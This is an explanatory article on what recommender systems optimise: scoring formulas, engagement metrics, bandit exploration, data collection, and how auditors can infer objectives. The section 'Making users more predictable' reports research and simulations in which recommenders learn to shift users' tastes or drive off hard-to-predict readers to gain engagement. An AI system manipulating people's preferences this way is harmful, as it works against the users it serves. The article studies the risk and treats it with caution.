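# What recommender systems optimise besides engagement, and how outsiders can audit it

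## How recommender systems work and what "objective" means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a much larger stock of posts, videos, songs, products, hotels, jobs or other people. One of the earliest, GroupLens, appeared in 1994. It asked readers of Usenet, the main discussion forum of the early internet, to rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted which other posts they would rate highly. Amazon brought recommendations to online shopping on a large scale in the late 1990s, and the social media companies followed in the 2010s. Recommender systems now fill the home pages of YouTube and Netflix and the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X.

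Many feeds roughly maximise engagement, the goal usually attributed to recommender systems. Engagement means measured user reactions such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies, shares and return visits. A company can also build a recommender to sell advertising, push its own products, promote certain accounts, improve its users' lives, or find out more about them. Outsiders have trouble telling which of these goals a given system serves, and it is harder because engineers, managers and critics use the word "objective" for different parts of the system.

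### From request to feed

When someone opens a video app, its servers must quickly narrow a huge stock of items to a handful. Lecture slides from CAIML (2026), a research centre at TU Wien, give the orders of magnitude as a billion items in stock, a thousand after the first cut, a hundred after ranking and about ten on display. Laura Edelson and her co-authors, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found the same three stages in all the social media feeds they compared: selecting an inventory, ranking it, and assembling the feed.

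The first stage, usually called retrieval or candidate generation, is fast and rough. It collects items from accounts the user follows, items those accounts have reacted to, and items with no declared connection to the user that resemble what they have watched. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a lightweight model then picks about 1,000 videos. The equivalent step for Reels leaves between 10 and 100, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*. Ranking cannot recover an item that retrieval missed, however well it would have scored.

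Next, a larger model estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each candidate, such as liking it, commenting, sharing it or watching to the end. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that the model in effect looks up how similar users reacted to similar items. It can measure similarity by social connections, age or language, but past behaviour matters most because there is so much data on it. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

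The system then has to turn several predictions into one ranking. The common solution is a weighted sum, the scoring formula:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

This example uses three candidate videos with invented probabilities and weights. The weights are 1 for a like, 15 for a comment and 2 for watching to the end.

| Candidate | Like | Comment | Watch to end | Score |
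|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Political quarrel | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 1.54 |
| Piano lesson | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The quarrel ranks first, and 0.90 of its 1.54 points come from the comment term. If the engineers cut the comment weight from 15 to 3, the cooking video leads with 0.93, ahead of the quarrel at 0.82 and the third item at 0.64. The cooking video and the quarrel change places at a weight of 5.2. The user and the predictions stay the same, so the ranking changes only because someone has changed how much they value a comment.

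Real formulas have this shape, including the one in the source code that X has released. Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" formula also adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. According to Narayanan's reconstruction from leaked documents and press reports, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like in that formula, until Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020. The full ranking algorithm is usually more complicated than a short sum. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, mentions hundreds of additional terms and weights that change with context.

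A high position in the feed is weak evidence of a high score, because platforms adjust the feed after scoring items. Filters remove or demote items that break or nearly break the platform's rules. Mixing rules spread the feed across creators and topics, since a user's favourite poster would otherwise take most of the places. The platform also inserts advertisements and its own notices, such as voting information. Leaked TikTok documents cited by Edelson and her co-authors describe "heating", in which staff push chosen videos into feeds until they reach a set number of views.

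Some companies are replacing parts of this chain with generative recommenders, which produce the codes of items to show in much the way a language model produces words. Netflix has tested one that builds the whole homepage, *GenPage* (2026), against its established multi-stage system. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows from published descriptions of deployed systems that the generative model more often only retrieves hundreds of candidates and passes them to a conventional ranker. The paper adds that even OneRec, the system from the Chinese video company Kuaishou that pioneered the end-to-end approach, works best this way. Compared with the old chain, time in the app was practically unchanged (+0.01%) when Kuaishou showed users the model's own top picks, but rose by 0.54% when a separate reward model chose among the candidates.

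Generative recommenders mostly change where to look for what a system optimises. Developers often train them a second time against a reward, and part of the judgement that used to be in the weights is now in that reward. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) surveys deployed systems and reports that the reward comes from a learned model of preferences, from an existing ranking model or directly from user feedback, depending on the company.

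### Why engagement, and what it misses

A company may want advertising revenue, loyal customers or a good reputation. These goals don't help a computer choose which of two videos to show someone, because nobody can trace a result such as next year's revenue back to that one choice. Engagement can guide the choice because the system can record, within seconds and at no extra cost, whether the person reacts to each item on the screen.

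Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that early designers tried asking people for ratings, but users would not rate every post they read or film they watched. Designers turned instead to clicks and purchases, and later to formulas that combine many kinds of behaviour. YouTube engineers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up ratings because they had orders of magnitude more completed views. Advertising only partly explains the reliance on engagement. *Beyond Engagement* notes that engagement also dominates recommendation at public-interest organisations such as the BBC, because a service that produces no engagement has no users, however it is funded.

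There is also decent evidence that ranking of this kind keeps people on a platform. In 2020 researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a largely chronological feed, and over three months time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect several such results, point out that the comparison group in these experiments gets the full production ranking, which includes terms besides predicted engagement, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to engagement prediction.

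Engagement is a much less reliable measure of value to the user. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks but disappoints readers. In 2012 YouTube moved away from maximising clicks and gave weight to watch time, which addresses the viewer who leaves after ten seconds but not the one who watches for an hour and regrets it. Engagement also does poorly in direct comparisons with what people say they want. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company's earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3% when checked against survey answers, meaning that fewer than half of the matches they identified were real by the users' own account. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm chose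 for them.

Surveys are an imperfect measure because answers shift with the wording of the question and few people respond, so platforms have to predict everyone else's answers. One platform at the workshop said that predicted and actual answers typically have a correlation of only about 0.2. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, doubt that the standard justification for recommenders is coherent. That justification is that recommenders estimate people's preferences and so find good items for them.

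Recommender systems also have to balance exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means recommending what the system already predicts the user will respond to. Exploration means recommending an item whose reception is uncertain, in order to improve later predictions. The piano lesson in the table came last, but if this user has hardly ever seen a music lesson, the 0.25 chance of watching to the end is little more than a guess. Showing the lesson once would improve the guess. It would also mean giving up the engagement that a safer video would probably have earned in that slot, while any benefit would come over the following weeks. Researchers have developed a class of algorithms for managing this trade-off, and Narayanan singles out TikTok for its emphasis on exploration.

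Unfamiliar items can also reach a feed because mixing rules add variety, partly in case the predictions are wrong, or because an advertiser paid for the placement.

### Four meanings of "objective"

When people say that a platform optimises for something, they may mean any of the following.

- The scoring formula: the weighted sum that orders items during a request.
- The training target: the outcome that engineers train a model to predict, such as whether the user watches to the end.
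- The launch metric: the measurement that decides whether a change goes out to everyone. The company tries the change on a random group of users, typically for one or two weeks, and compares them with the rest (an A/B test).
- The company's purpose: what its owners and managers want the system to achieve.

Cunningham and colleagues draw a similar distinction but use different levels. They have no separate level for training targets, and they split experiments into short launch tests and "holdback" comparisons, in which some users go without the new features for six to twelve months. Their top level consists of the measurable goals of a team or company, such as daily active users or revenue, which are narrower than purpose and easier to observe.

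Facebook Reels shows all four. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests on a scale from 1 to 5, reduces the answers to two classes, and trains a small model to predict them. These answers are the training target. The model's prediction is one of several inputs to the final scoring formula, where it modestly boosts some videos and demotes others. To support the decision to deploy, Meta cites an improvement in its most important retention metric. An A/B test with more than 10 million users also showed 5.2% more total engagement and 6.84% fewer low survey ratings. Meta's stated purpose is to satisfy users and get them to return more often. The statement "Reels now optimises for users' true interests" is therefore accurate for one model's training target and partly accurate for the scoring formula, but it barely describes the deployment criterion or the company's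 purpose.

In that case everything moved in a direction Meta liked, but in early 2021 Facebook faced a trade-off. It had surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained models on the answers and used them to demote the bad ones. The first working version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. An outsider who could read only the formula would have found a term for the good of the world, but would not have seen that its strength depended on how often people opened the app.

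The levels can also diverge because short-term and long-term effects differ, even when the purpose stays fixed. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer quality terms and therefore, among other things, less protection from clickbait. After a month these users viewed about 0.4% more items than others, but after two years they were less active. A company that wanted only loyal users but judged changes by a two-week test could well have dropped the quality terms and lost some of those users. YouTube saw something similar when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group.

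### The range of possible goals

*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026), by a lawyer and an economist at the University of Mannheim, gives the fullest recent list of purposes a recommender system could serve. The paper starts from a benchmark of independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no stake in the outcome would recommend, and sets out fifteen other objectives that could lead a platform to depart from it.

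| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice |
| Immediate value capture | Third-party transaction monetisation; own-offer monetisation; end-user surplus extraction; sponsored recommendation; advertising inventory generation; preference learning |
| Future value creation | Engagement and retention; perception shaping; operational demand steering; ecosystem dependence; preserving the gateway |
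| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; platform integrity and safety |

Some of these are ordinary commerce. A hotel site that earns a commission on each booking gains by recommending slightly more expensive hotels (third-party transaction monetisation). A shop that moves its own brand up the page is monetising its own offer. "Preserving the gateway" is less obvious. For instance, a platform can show sellers less prominently if they offer better terms elsewhere, so that customers have less reason to leave.

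Preference learning, which Franck and Peitz list separately from engagement and retention, is the entry that matters most for the question of learning about users. The separation makes sense because a platform could show an item to learn something useful for advertising or product planning, even if the user never engages more as a result. Franck and Peitz place preference learning among the objectives of immediate value capture and engagement among the investments in the future. One might expect the reverse, since data about a user usually becomes useful later. Perhaps they count the data itself as valuable, as their abstract's name for the first group, "direct commercial and data objectives", suggests. A goal's place in a taxonomy shows that it is conceivable and distinct, but we would need evidence to know whether any platform gives it weight.

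A companion paper, Franck and Peitz's *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), shows how a single number in a formula can settle whose interests count. Let v be the platform's estimate of what an offer is worth to the user, p its price, and rank offers by

score = v − αp.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one hotel is worth €150 to a guest and costs €100, while another is worth €160 and costs €120. With α = 0, the system ignores price and ranks the second hotel higher because it is worth €10 more to the guest. With α = 1, it ranks by what the guest gains after paying, so the first hotel ranks higher, with a gain of €50 compared with €40.

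If the platform instead gives a weight λ to the guest's gain and 1 − λ to the seller's profit, and all sellers have the same costs, it ranks offers the same way as the formula above with α = 2 − 1/λ. Full weight on guests gives α = 1, and equal weights give α = 0. If guests get less than half the weight, α is negative, and a higher price improves an offer's position. But α = 0 could equally result from engineers never thinking to include the price, so even an exact formula may not reveal the motive behind it.

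Computer scientists have their own literature on systems with several goals. Jannach (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, sorts the competing objectives into five types: the quality of recommendations, the interests of different stakeholders, short versus long time horizons, the user interface, and technical properties of the system. These overlap a lot with the Mannheim list. Jannach also uses the hotel site as an example, and adds that the site may also have to give every property enough exposure to keep its owner from leaving. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, argue that such a system therefore can't be judged by its benefit to a single group alone.

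The two schemes differ mainly in their standpoint. Jannach writes for designers, who know their goals and want to balance them. Franck and Peitz write for competition authorities and courts, which must infer a platform's goals from outside and may suspect that the platform does not want to disclose them. This may be why the two schemes treat learning about users so differently. Jannach does not include it among his five types of objective. His survey covers exploration, but as a technique for helping people discover things they will like.

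## Why a system built for engagement also learns about its users

A recommender built for engagement has to learn about its users, and it can do much of that learning without giving up any engagement. It shows a cooking video because a click is likely, records whether the user clicked, and adjusts its predictions. Exploration, as with the piano lesson, does sacrifice some immediate engagement, but a system built purely for engagement should still explore sometimes. We can use theory to estimate roughly how often, and only exploration beyond that amount needs another explanation.

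### The bandit problem

Mathematicians call the trade-off between exploitation and exploration the multi-armed bandit problem, after an old nickname for slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and must choose which lever to pull with each coin. Each pull may produce a payout, and it gives the gambler some evidence about that machine only. In a recommender, the levers are items or topics, and the payout is a like, a click or a few minutes of watching. Researchers usually score a strategy by its regret, which is the gap between its total payout and the payout from choosing the best lever every time.

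How much the gambler should experiment depends on how much they value later payouts. In 1952 the statistician Herbert Robbins observed that a strategy aiming at the best long-run average must keep returning to every lever, however rarely, because a run of bad luck can make the best one look poor. But if later payouts count for less than earlier ones, the optimal strategy eventually settles on one lever for good, and it may be the wrong one, according to a 1974 result cited in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025). So a recommender can follow the optimal strategy for discounted engagement and still stop learning about a user before it finds what they like most.

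The simplest way to explore is to occasionally show a random item. In *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems*, Zhu and Van Roy (2023) call this the most common exploration method in recommenders. It wastes trials because it is as likely to show a hopeless item as a promising one.

Upper-confidence-bound methods explore more selectively by adding a bonus to each item's estimated value. The bonus is larger the less often the system has shown the item. A common version is √(ln t / n), where t is the total number of showings so far and n is the number for this item. Suppose the system has shown one topic 90 times, with a like rate of 50%, and another 10 times, with a like rate of 40%. The bonuses are 0.23 and 0.68, which bring the totals to 0.73 and 1.08, so the system shows the second topic next. The second topic's bonus shrinks with each showing, so if its like rate stays lower, the system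 eventually returns to the first.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for assigning treatments in medical trials, uses chance instead of a bonus. For each item, the system keeps a range of plausible values with probabilities attached and draws one at random according to those probabilities. It then shows the item with the highest draw, so each item's chance of being shown roughly matches the estimated probability that it is the best one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes exploration as an investment in information that may improve later performance, and lists recommendation among the method's uses.

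Neither method calculates how much a showing would teach. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed one that does. For every possible mix of actions, information-directed sampling works out the expected regret in the next step and the expected information about which action is best, and picks the mix with the lowest ratio

(expected regret)² / information gained.

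Information-directed sampling is useful when one recommendation can reveal something about many others. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a shop shows a customer several products at a time without knowing which of many types the customer wants. Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound methods fill the whole display with a single type, because only such a display could turn out to be optimal. Information-directed sampling shows a mixture of types. If there are 100 types and ten places in the display, and the customer has strong preferences, it finds the right type in at most about ten rounds, while the other two methods may need about a hundred.

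### A worked example with two topics

A small invented example shows what engagement alone can justify. A user likes items on topic A with probability 0.5, and the system has enough data to be sure of this. Topic B is new to the user. There is a 0.3 chance that they will love it and like its items with probability 0.8, and a 0.7 chance that they will like its items with probability only 0.2. Showing the user one item on topic B reveals which is true.

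The expected number of likes from showing B once is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Showing A would bring 0.5, so trying B gives up an expected 0.12 likes. If B turns out well, every later slot can bring 0.8 likes instead of 0.5. Otherwise, the system goes back to A and loses nothing more. The expected gain for each later slot is therefore 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.09 likes.

Showing the item fully resolves a 30/70 uncertainty, which yields 0.88 bits of information. If the system's objective rewards information separately, that reward can make up for a shortfall in likes.

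| Later slots | Likes given up now | Likes gained later | Balance | Value per bit needed to show B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.14 likes |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 likes |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | +0.06 | none |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.90 | +0.78 | none |

A system that optimises only for likes and plans perfectly will explore when at least two more slots follow, but never in the last slot. A system that also optimises for information will show B even in the last slot if one bit of information is worth more than about 0.14 likes.

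The assumption that one showing settles the matter is optimistic. If the system sees only whether the user pressed "like", a single showing of B yields 0.24 bits of information, and a bit would have to be worth about half a like to justify showing B in the last slot. A system that counts only likes would need three later slots before showing B was worthwhile, and even then the expected gain is less than 0.01 likes. When the evidence is noisier, an engagement-driven system needs more later slots before it will experiment.

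The standard methods plan imperfectly and don't account for how many slots remain. Thompson sampling draws the value 0.8 for B in 30% of cases, so it shows B 30% of the time, in the last slot as in the first. Information-directed sampling shows B with probability 0.75. An upper-confidence-bound method that treats 0.8 as plausible shows B every time. Designers built these methods for long or unknown horizons, where ignoring the end does little harm. A feed that experiments in a user's last slot may therefore be running a standard method meant only to collect likes.

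Reading the code could mislead too. Qu and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling with two options amounts to choosing, at each step, the mix whose expected payoff x makes

(m − x)² + u·x

as small as possible. Here m is the payoff the system could expect if it knew the better option, and u measures the remaining doubt about which option that is. In the example m is 0.59 and u is 0.252. The minimum lies at x = 0.464, compared with 0.5 for always showing A, so doubt costs the system 0.036 likes in that slot. After one showing of B the doubt is gone, u drops to zero, and the system simply picks the better topic. An auditor who found something like u in a scoring formula could easily take it for an interest in data, when it is part of a method for earning the most likes.

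### Learning as a means and learning as a goal

The distinction comes down to one weight. Let a system rank its choices by

likes expected now + likes expected later + λ × bits of information.

When λ is zero, learning serves only to increase likes, so the system experiments only as far as later likes make up for those lost by experimenting. A λ above zero makes learning a separate objective of the scoring formula, because information then counts even if it never leads to another like.

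In practice a positive λ may still be instrumental, because developers can use it as a stand-in for later likes that the system does not calculate. In the two-topic case, 0.88 bits of information are worth 0.09 likes for each later slot, or about 0.10 likes per bit. A system that scores only the current slot but adds 0.20 likes per bit will therefore give a showing of B almost the same value as a perfect planner would with two slots to come. Learning is a separate objective only to the extent that λ exceeds what the information adds to later engagement. Establishing that requires knowing both λ and the later engagement.

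Russo and Van Roy give an example of a shop that can fully satisfy a customer without learning anything about them. The shop can display any number of its products at once, and the customer picks one. The customer's favourite gives a satisfaction of 1, the second choice 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Displaying everything always lets the customer find the favourite. If the shop's objective also includes a term that rewards information about the customer's full ranking of the products, the shop still starts by displaying everything, but in the next round it removes the favourite to see what the customer picks instead, then removes that as well. With 1,000 products, the second round yields almost ten bits and lowers satisfaction by half a point, so a weight of little more than 0.05 points per bit is enough to make the shop remove the favourite.

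Russo and Van Roy present this as a design error, which information-directed sampling avoids by counting only information about which action is best. It might not be an error for a platform that has other uses for the ranking. Either way, the user gets worse recommendations so that the system can gain knowledge that can't improve them.

### How much exploration engagement justifies

Most bandit methods gather information only from the immediate reaction to each item. Zhu and Van Roy point out that the useful reaction may come much later, for instance when someone gives a news app a good rating after a series of suitable articles. They propose deep exploration, which probes for delayed feedback over a sequence of recommendations.

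Zhu and Van Roy's simplest example has one user and two genres, and the user gives no feedback until the system has recommended the right genre T times in a row. A system that explores at random must find the one correct sequence among 2^T, which takes about a thousand visits when T = 10. Thompson sampling applied to single reactions does no better. A standard upper-confidence-bound method does worse, because it lowers the bonus of whatever it has just shown, so it keeps alternating between the genres and never completes the sequence. Deep exploration draws a plausible value for a whole course of action and sticks with it until the user leaves, so it has an even chance of success on the first visit. Zhu and Van Roy also report large gains in more realistic tests, but those used industrial simulators, and the artificial example favours their method by design.

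If feeds worked this way, a system optimising for engagement could fill a user's entire visit with an unfamiliar theme, even if the user showed no enthusiasm for it. Poor short-term engagement is therefore weak evidence that a platform is collecting information for some other purpose.

A platform that maximises engagement can also explore too little from the user's point of view. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items at a time. Popular items please everyone moderately, while niche items delight a small fraction of users and mildly put off the rest. The user picks one item or neither, and the platform counts any pick as engagement. If the fraction of niche fans is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item to anyone.

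This happens because engagement has a ceiling. With the paper's values, a user shown two popular items picks one about 84% of the time. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers this to about 76% for an ordinary user and raises it to nearly 100% for a fan. If one user in a thousand is a fan and each round counts 1% less than the one before, the first round with a niche item loses about 0.09 picks per user, while all the later gains from fans add up to only about 0.015. Fans may enjoy the niche item enormously, but each pick still counts as one.

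Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with one that starts with a popular and a niche item and returns to popular items once the user's choices make a taste for the niche seem less likely than before. With the same 1% discount, engagement falls by 0.12% and users' total benefit rises by 53.4%. Engagement falls so little because most users reveal their tastes in little more than one round. If the platform considers only the current round, engagement falls by 10.6%.

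The 53.4% figure comes from a model that fixes the average value of niche items at zero, so the rarer the fans, the more each of them must enjoy the niche. With one fan per thousand, a fan values a niche item at 999, compared with 1 for a popular item. Few people enjoy anything that much more than ordinary television. Besbes and colleagues got similar results with less extreme distributions, and they acknowledge that the model leaves out boredom and changing tastes. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. The result also suggests that when a platform experiments more than engagement justifies, it may be harvesting data, as is usually suspected, or it may be giving weight to users' enjoyment.

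Google researchers have built a bonus for discovery into a working system. The system, described in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), multiplies the training reward when a user enjoys an item from a topic they have not recently engaged with. In live tests with a multiplier of four, people enjoyed the platform more and returned on more days. The bonus is zero if the user doesn't respond, even though that would also be informative. So in the two-topic example it would reward only the 38% of showings that end in a like, whereas a weight on bits would reward all of them. Discovery is a separate objective for the model because it is part of the training target. But the researchers measured success by enjoyment and return visits, so as far as the published account shows, the company values discovery as a way to increase those.

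### Other uses for the information

So far, the person who sits through the experiment also gets the benefit, but often other people do. If the system is learning about the quality of a new video rather than one person's taste, the first viewer's reaction can improve recommendations for everyone after them. With 1,000 later viewers who share the same taste, the gain of 0.09 likes per slot adds up to 90 likes, for the same initial loss of 0.12. It then matters little whether a user is on their last slot, because the system can use what it learns for other users.

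*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) describes a conflict between gathering information from users and giving them good advice. It cites the navigation app Waze, whose president said it sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about it. In the paper's model, a planner advises users who arrive one after another, choose between two options of unknown value, and care only about their own result. The first user takes the option that looks better in advance. If the result is poor, the planner sends the second user to the other option. If the result is better, a later user has to try the other option instead. Once both results are known, every later user gets the better option. The number of people who end up with the worse option stays below a fixed limit however many users follow.

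Users' trust limits how much a platform can experiment with its recommendations. *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) models a platform that recommends a film to everyone if it has learned that the film is good. The platform may also recommend an unproven film to some users, which the paper calls spam, so that later users benefit from what it learns. Users can't tell these recommendations apart. Suppose they will watch only if the film has at least a 50% chance of being good, the initial chance is 45%, and the platform's own research identifies a good film 20% of the time. If the platform recommended every film to everyone, a recommendation would carry no information and nobody would watch. With these figures, it can recommend an unproven film to at most 47% of users before they stop following its advice. When learning continues over time, the best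 policy starts with very little spam, increases it as recommendations become more credible, and stops when too much time has passed without good news.

Both models assume that the platform aims at the welfare of its users as a whole. Kremer and colleagues defend this assumption for TripAdvisor, which earns its money from advertising, by arguing that it attracts the most visitors when it serves them well. That is plausible for hotel rankings, where a bad tip is easy to recognise, but harder to accept for a video feed, because engagement is only loosely related to what people value. Trust may also limit a video feed less, because when the next video plays automatically, users never have to decide whether to trust the recommendation.

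Advertising makes information about users valuable even if it doesn't improve later recommendations. If topic B is gardening, knowing that a user loves it helps the platform sell that user's attention to a lawnmower maker, and knowing that a user doesn't saves the lawnmower maker money. If finding out earns the platform more than 0.12 likes are worth to it, showing B is worthwhile even in the last slot. This would count as preference learning on Franck and Peitz's list. The platform would still be learning about users as a means to revenue, but its feed would give information more weight than later engagement justifies.

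Data can also protect a platform from competitors. *Data-enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, 2023) models firms that improve their products with customer data. It distinguishes learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for others, from learning within users, where the product gets better for a customer the more that customer uses it. In the two-topic example, a user who has discovered a love of gardening on one platform would have to go through the trial again on another. The first platform therefore has an advantage over a competitor with equally good software, and a reason to accept some loss today to gain that advantage.

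Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) makes the much stronger claim that companies such as Google and Facebook treat human experience as free raw material. According to Zuboff, they use some of the resulting data to improve their services and turn the rest, which she calls behavioural surplus, into predictions of people's behaviour that they sell to business customers. On this view, extracting data is the business aim, and the service exists to keep the data coming.

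Economists would reply that data is worth collecting only for what it later earns, whether through better recommendations, higher advertising prices or a lead over competitors. Zuboff could accept most of this, since in her account the companies sell what they extract. The two sides disagree more about how far the search for data governs everything else a company does than about whether data is a means to profit. A company may, for instance, collect data with no particular use in mind because it might find one later.

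For recommender systems, the more useful distinction is between recording behaviour and changing recommendations to provoke it. A platform can log every pause and swipe, keep the logs for years and use them to sell advertising, even if its scoring formula gives no weight to what it would learn about users. Recommendations that hold people's attention already produce a great deal of data. Zuboff's account could therefore be right about the business but explain little about why a particular video appeared on someone's screen.

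### Making users more predictable

A system can reduce its uncertainty about a user by learning the user's preferences or, in principle, by changing them. In the two-topic example, showing B removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty by revealing whether the user likes gardening. A feed that somehow put everyone off gardening would remove the same uncertainty without finding out anything.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that algorithms that maximise clicks already learn to change people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. In Russell's account, people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithms push users towards extremes. Russell counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

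*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system would act on an incentive to change its users. A system scored on predicting clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by changing its audience. Ordinary training largely fails to reward the second strategy, because the model learns from the next click and gets no feedback on how today's recommendation affects next month's users. Krueger and colleagues tested this with deliberately simple tasks in which a small sacrifice now makes later predictions easier. Models given standard training almost never learned to make that sacrifice. They often did when the researchers added an outer loop that trained many copies side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. The loop selected whatever worked over a longer period, including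 changes to the environment. One simple method with no outer loop, set to consider only the immediate reward, also learned to make the sacrifice in three of five runs, so short-sighted training is not a complete safeguard.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Each article the system ranked first increased the reader's interest in that topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, interests drifted further, and the audience changed more quickly. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. Part of the gain in predictability therefore came from driving away readers who were harder to predict, rather than from changing anyone's interests. They stress that they built the drift into the simulation. The experiment shows that changing the training method can increase that drift.

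Commercial platforms have something like an outer loop in their A/B tests, since they keep only the versions that do best. Whether this selects for versions that change users is an open question. A test of one or two weeks leaves little time for someone's tastes to shift and for the shift to show up in the metric.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes could change. They represented each taste as a direction on a circle and made users choose less randomly in certain regions, so that a system could get more engagement by moving users' tastes there. A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved nearly everyone's tastes to one region. It scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for a recommender trained only for the next choice. Judged by users' original tastes, the long-term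 recommender's score was −0.08 and the other's was 1.99. The second recommender also shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. When Carroll and colleagues penalised departures from users' original tastes, and from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, the long-term recommender's engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by users' original tastes rose to 6.21.

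These numbers also depend on the set-up, which Carroll and colleagues say they chose so that the long-term system would act on its incentive. They also assumed that users drift towards tastes that are convenient to have. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice. Their strongest reason to worry about real platforms is that companies including YouTube and Meta have adopted training for long-term engagement, which gives a system the incentive that next-click training mostly hides.

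The incentive to change people's tastes may still be too weak to matter in a deployed system. The system would have to detect the slow effect of its recommendations on tastes from very noisy data, when it could gain much more easily by showing people what they already like. Neither simulation tests whether the incentive is strong enough under these conditions, because both make tastes easy to change.

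It is also hard to say what would count as a change in preferences. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) consider it clear that personalised systems change what people do, but less clear that they change what people prefer. Someone who discovers a gardening channel and then watches every episode becomes much easier to predict, but may have wanted such a channel all along. To support Russell's claim, researchers would have to randomly assign people to long-term and short-term versions of a real recommender and measure their preferences outside the feed, before and after.

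## What recommendations can and cannot reveal about an objective

Outsiders can usually see what a recommender shows, but not the formula or the predictions behind it. To audit its objective, they have to infer its goal from its behaviour, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer specifies a reward, a number for each outcome, and a program learns to collect as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start from the actions and work out which reward would explain them. In an audit, each recommendation is an action, and the unknown reward is the objective.

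Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons for it. First, a reward that is the same whatever the agent does fits any behaviour. Second, multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change the agent's choices. Third, two rewards that really differ may favour the same choices in every situation the observer has seen. The first two are minor problems for auditors, because nobody thinks platforms are indifferent to what they recommend, and only the relative weights matter. The third is harder to dismiss, because different goals can lead to the same recommendations.

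### An example with two posts

Suppose a feed ranks posts by predicted likes and replies. A like counts 1 and a reply counts w. For a certain user, post X has a like probability of 0.10 and a reply probability of 0.02, while post Y has 0.06 and 0.05. The scores are

X: 0.10 + 0.02w

Y: 0.06 + 0.05w

X ranks first if 0.04 is greater than 0.03w, where w is the weight of a reply relative to a like. Seeing X on top therefore shows only that a reply counts for less than 4/3 of a like. X would rank first whether the engineers ignored replies, penalised them or valued them as much as likes.

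More posts narrow the range. If a post with probabilities of 0.07 and 0.06 ranks above X, w must be greater than 0.75. With enough well-chosen posts, an auditor who knew the probabilities could estimate w quite closely.

The ranking depends on what the platform predicts for this user at this moment. An outsider doesn't know those predictions, and public like counts are a poor guide to them. If the platform actually gives Y a reply probability of 0.03, X ranks first for any w below 4. If it gives Y 0.02 or less, X ranks first for every positive w, so an outsider can't learn from seeing X first how much replies count.

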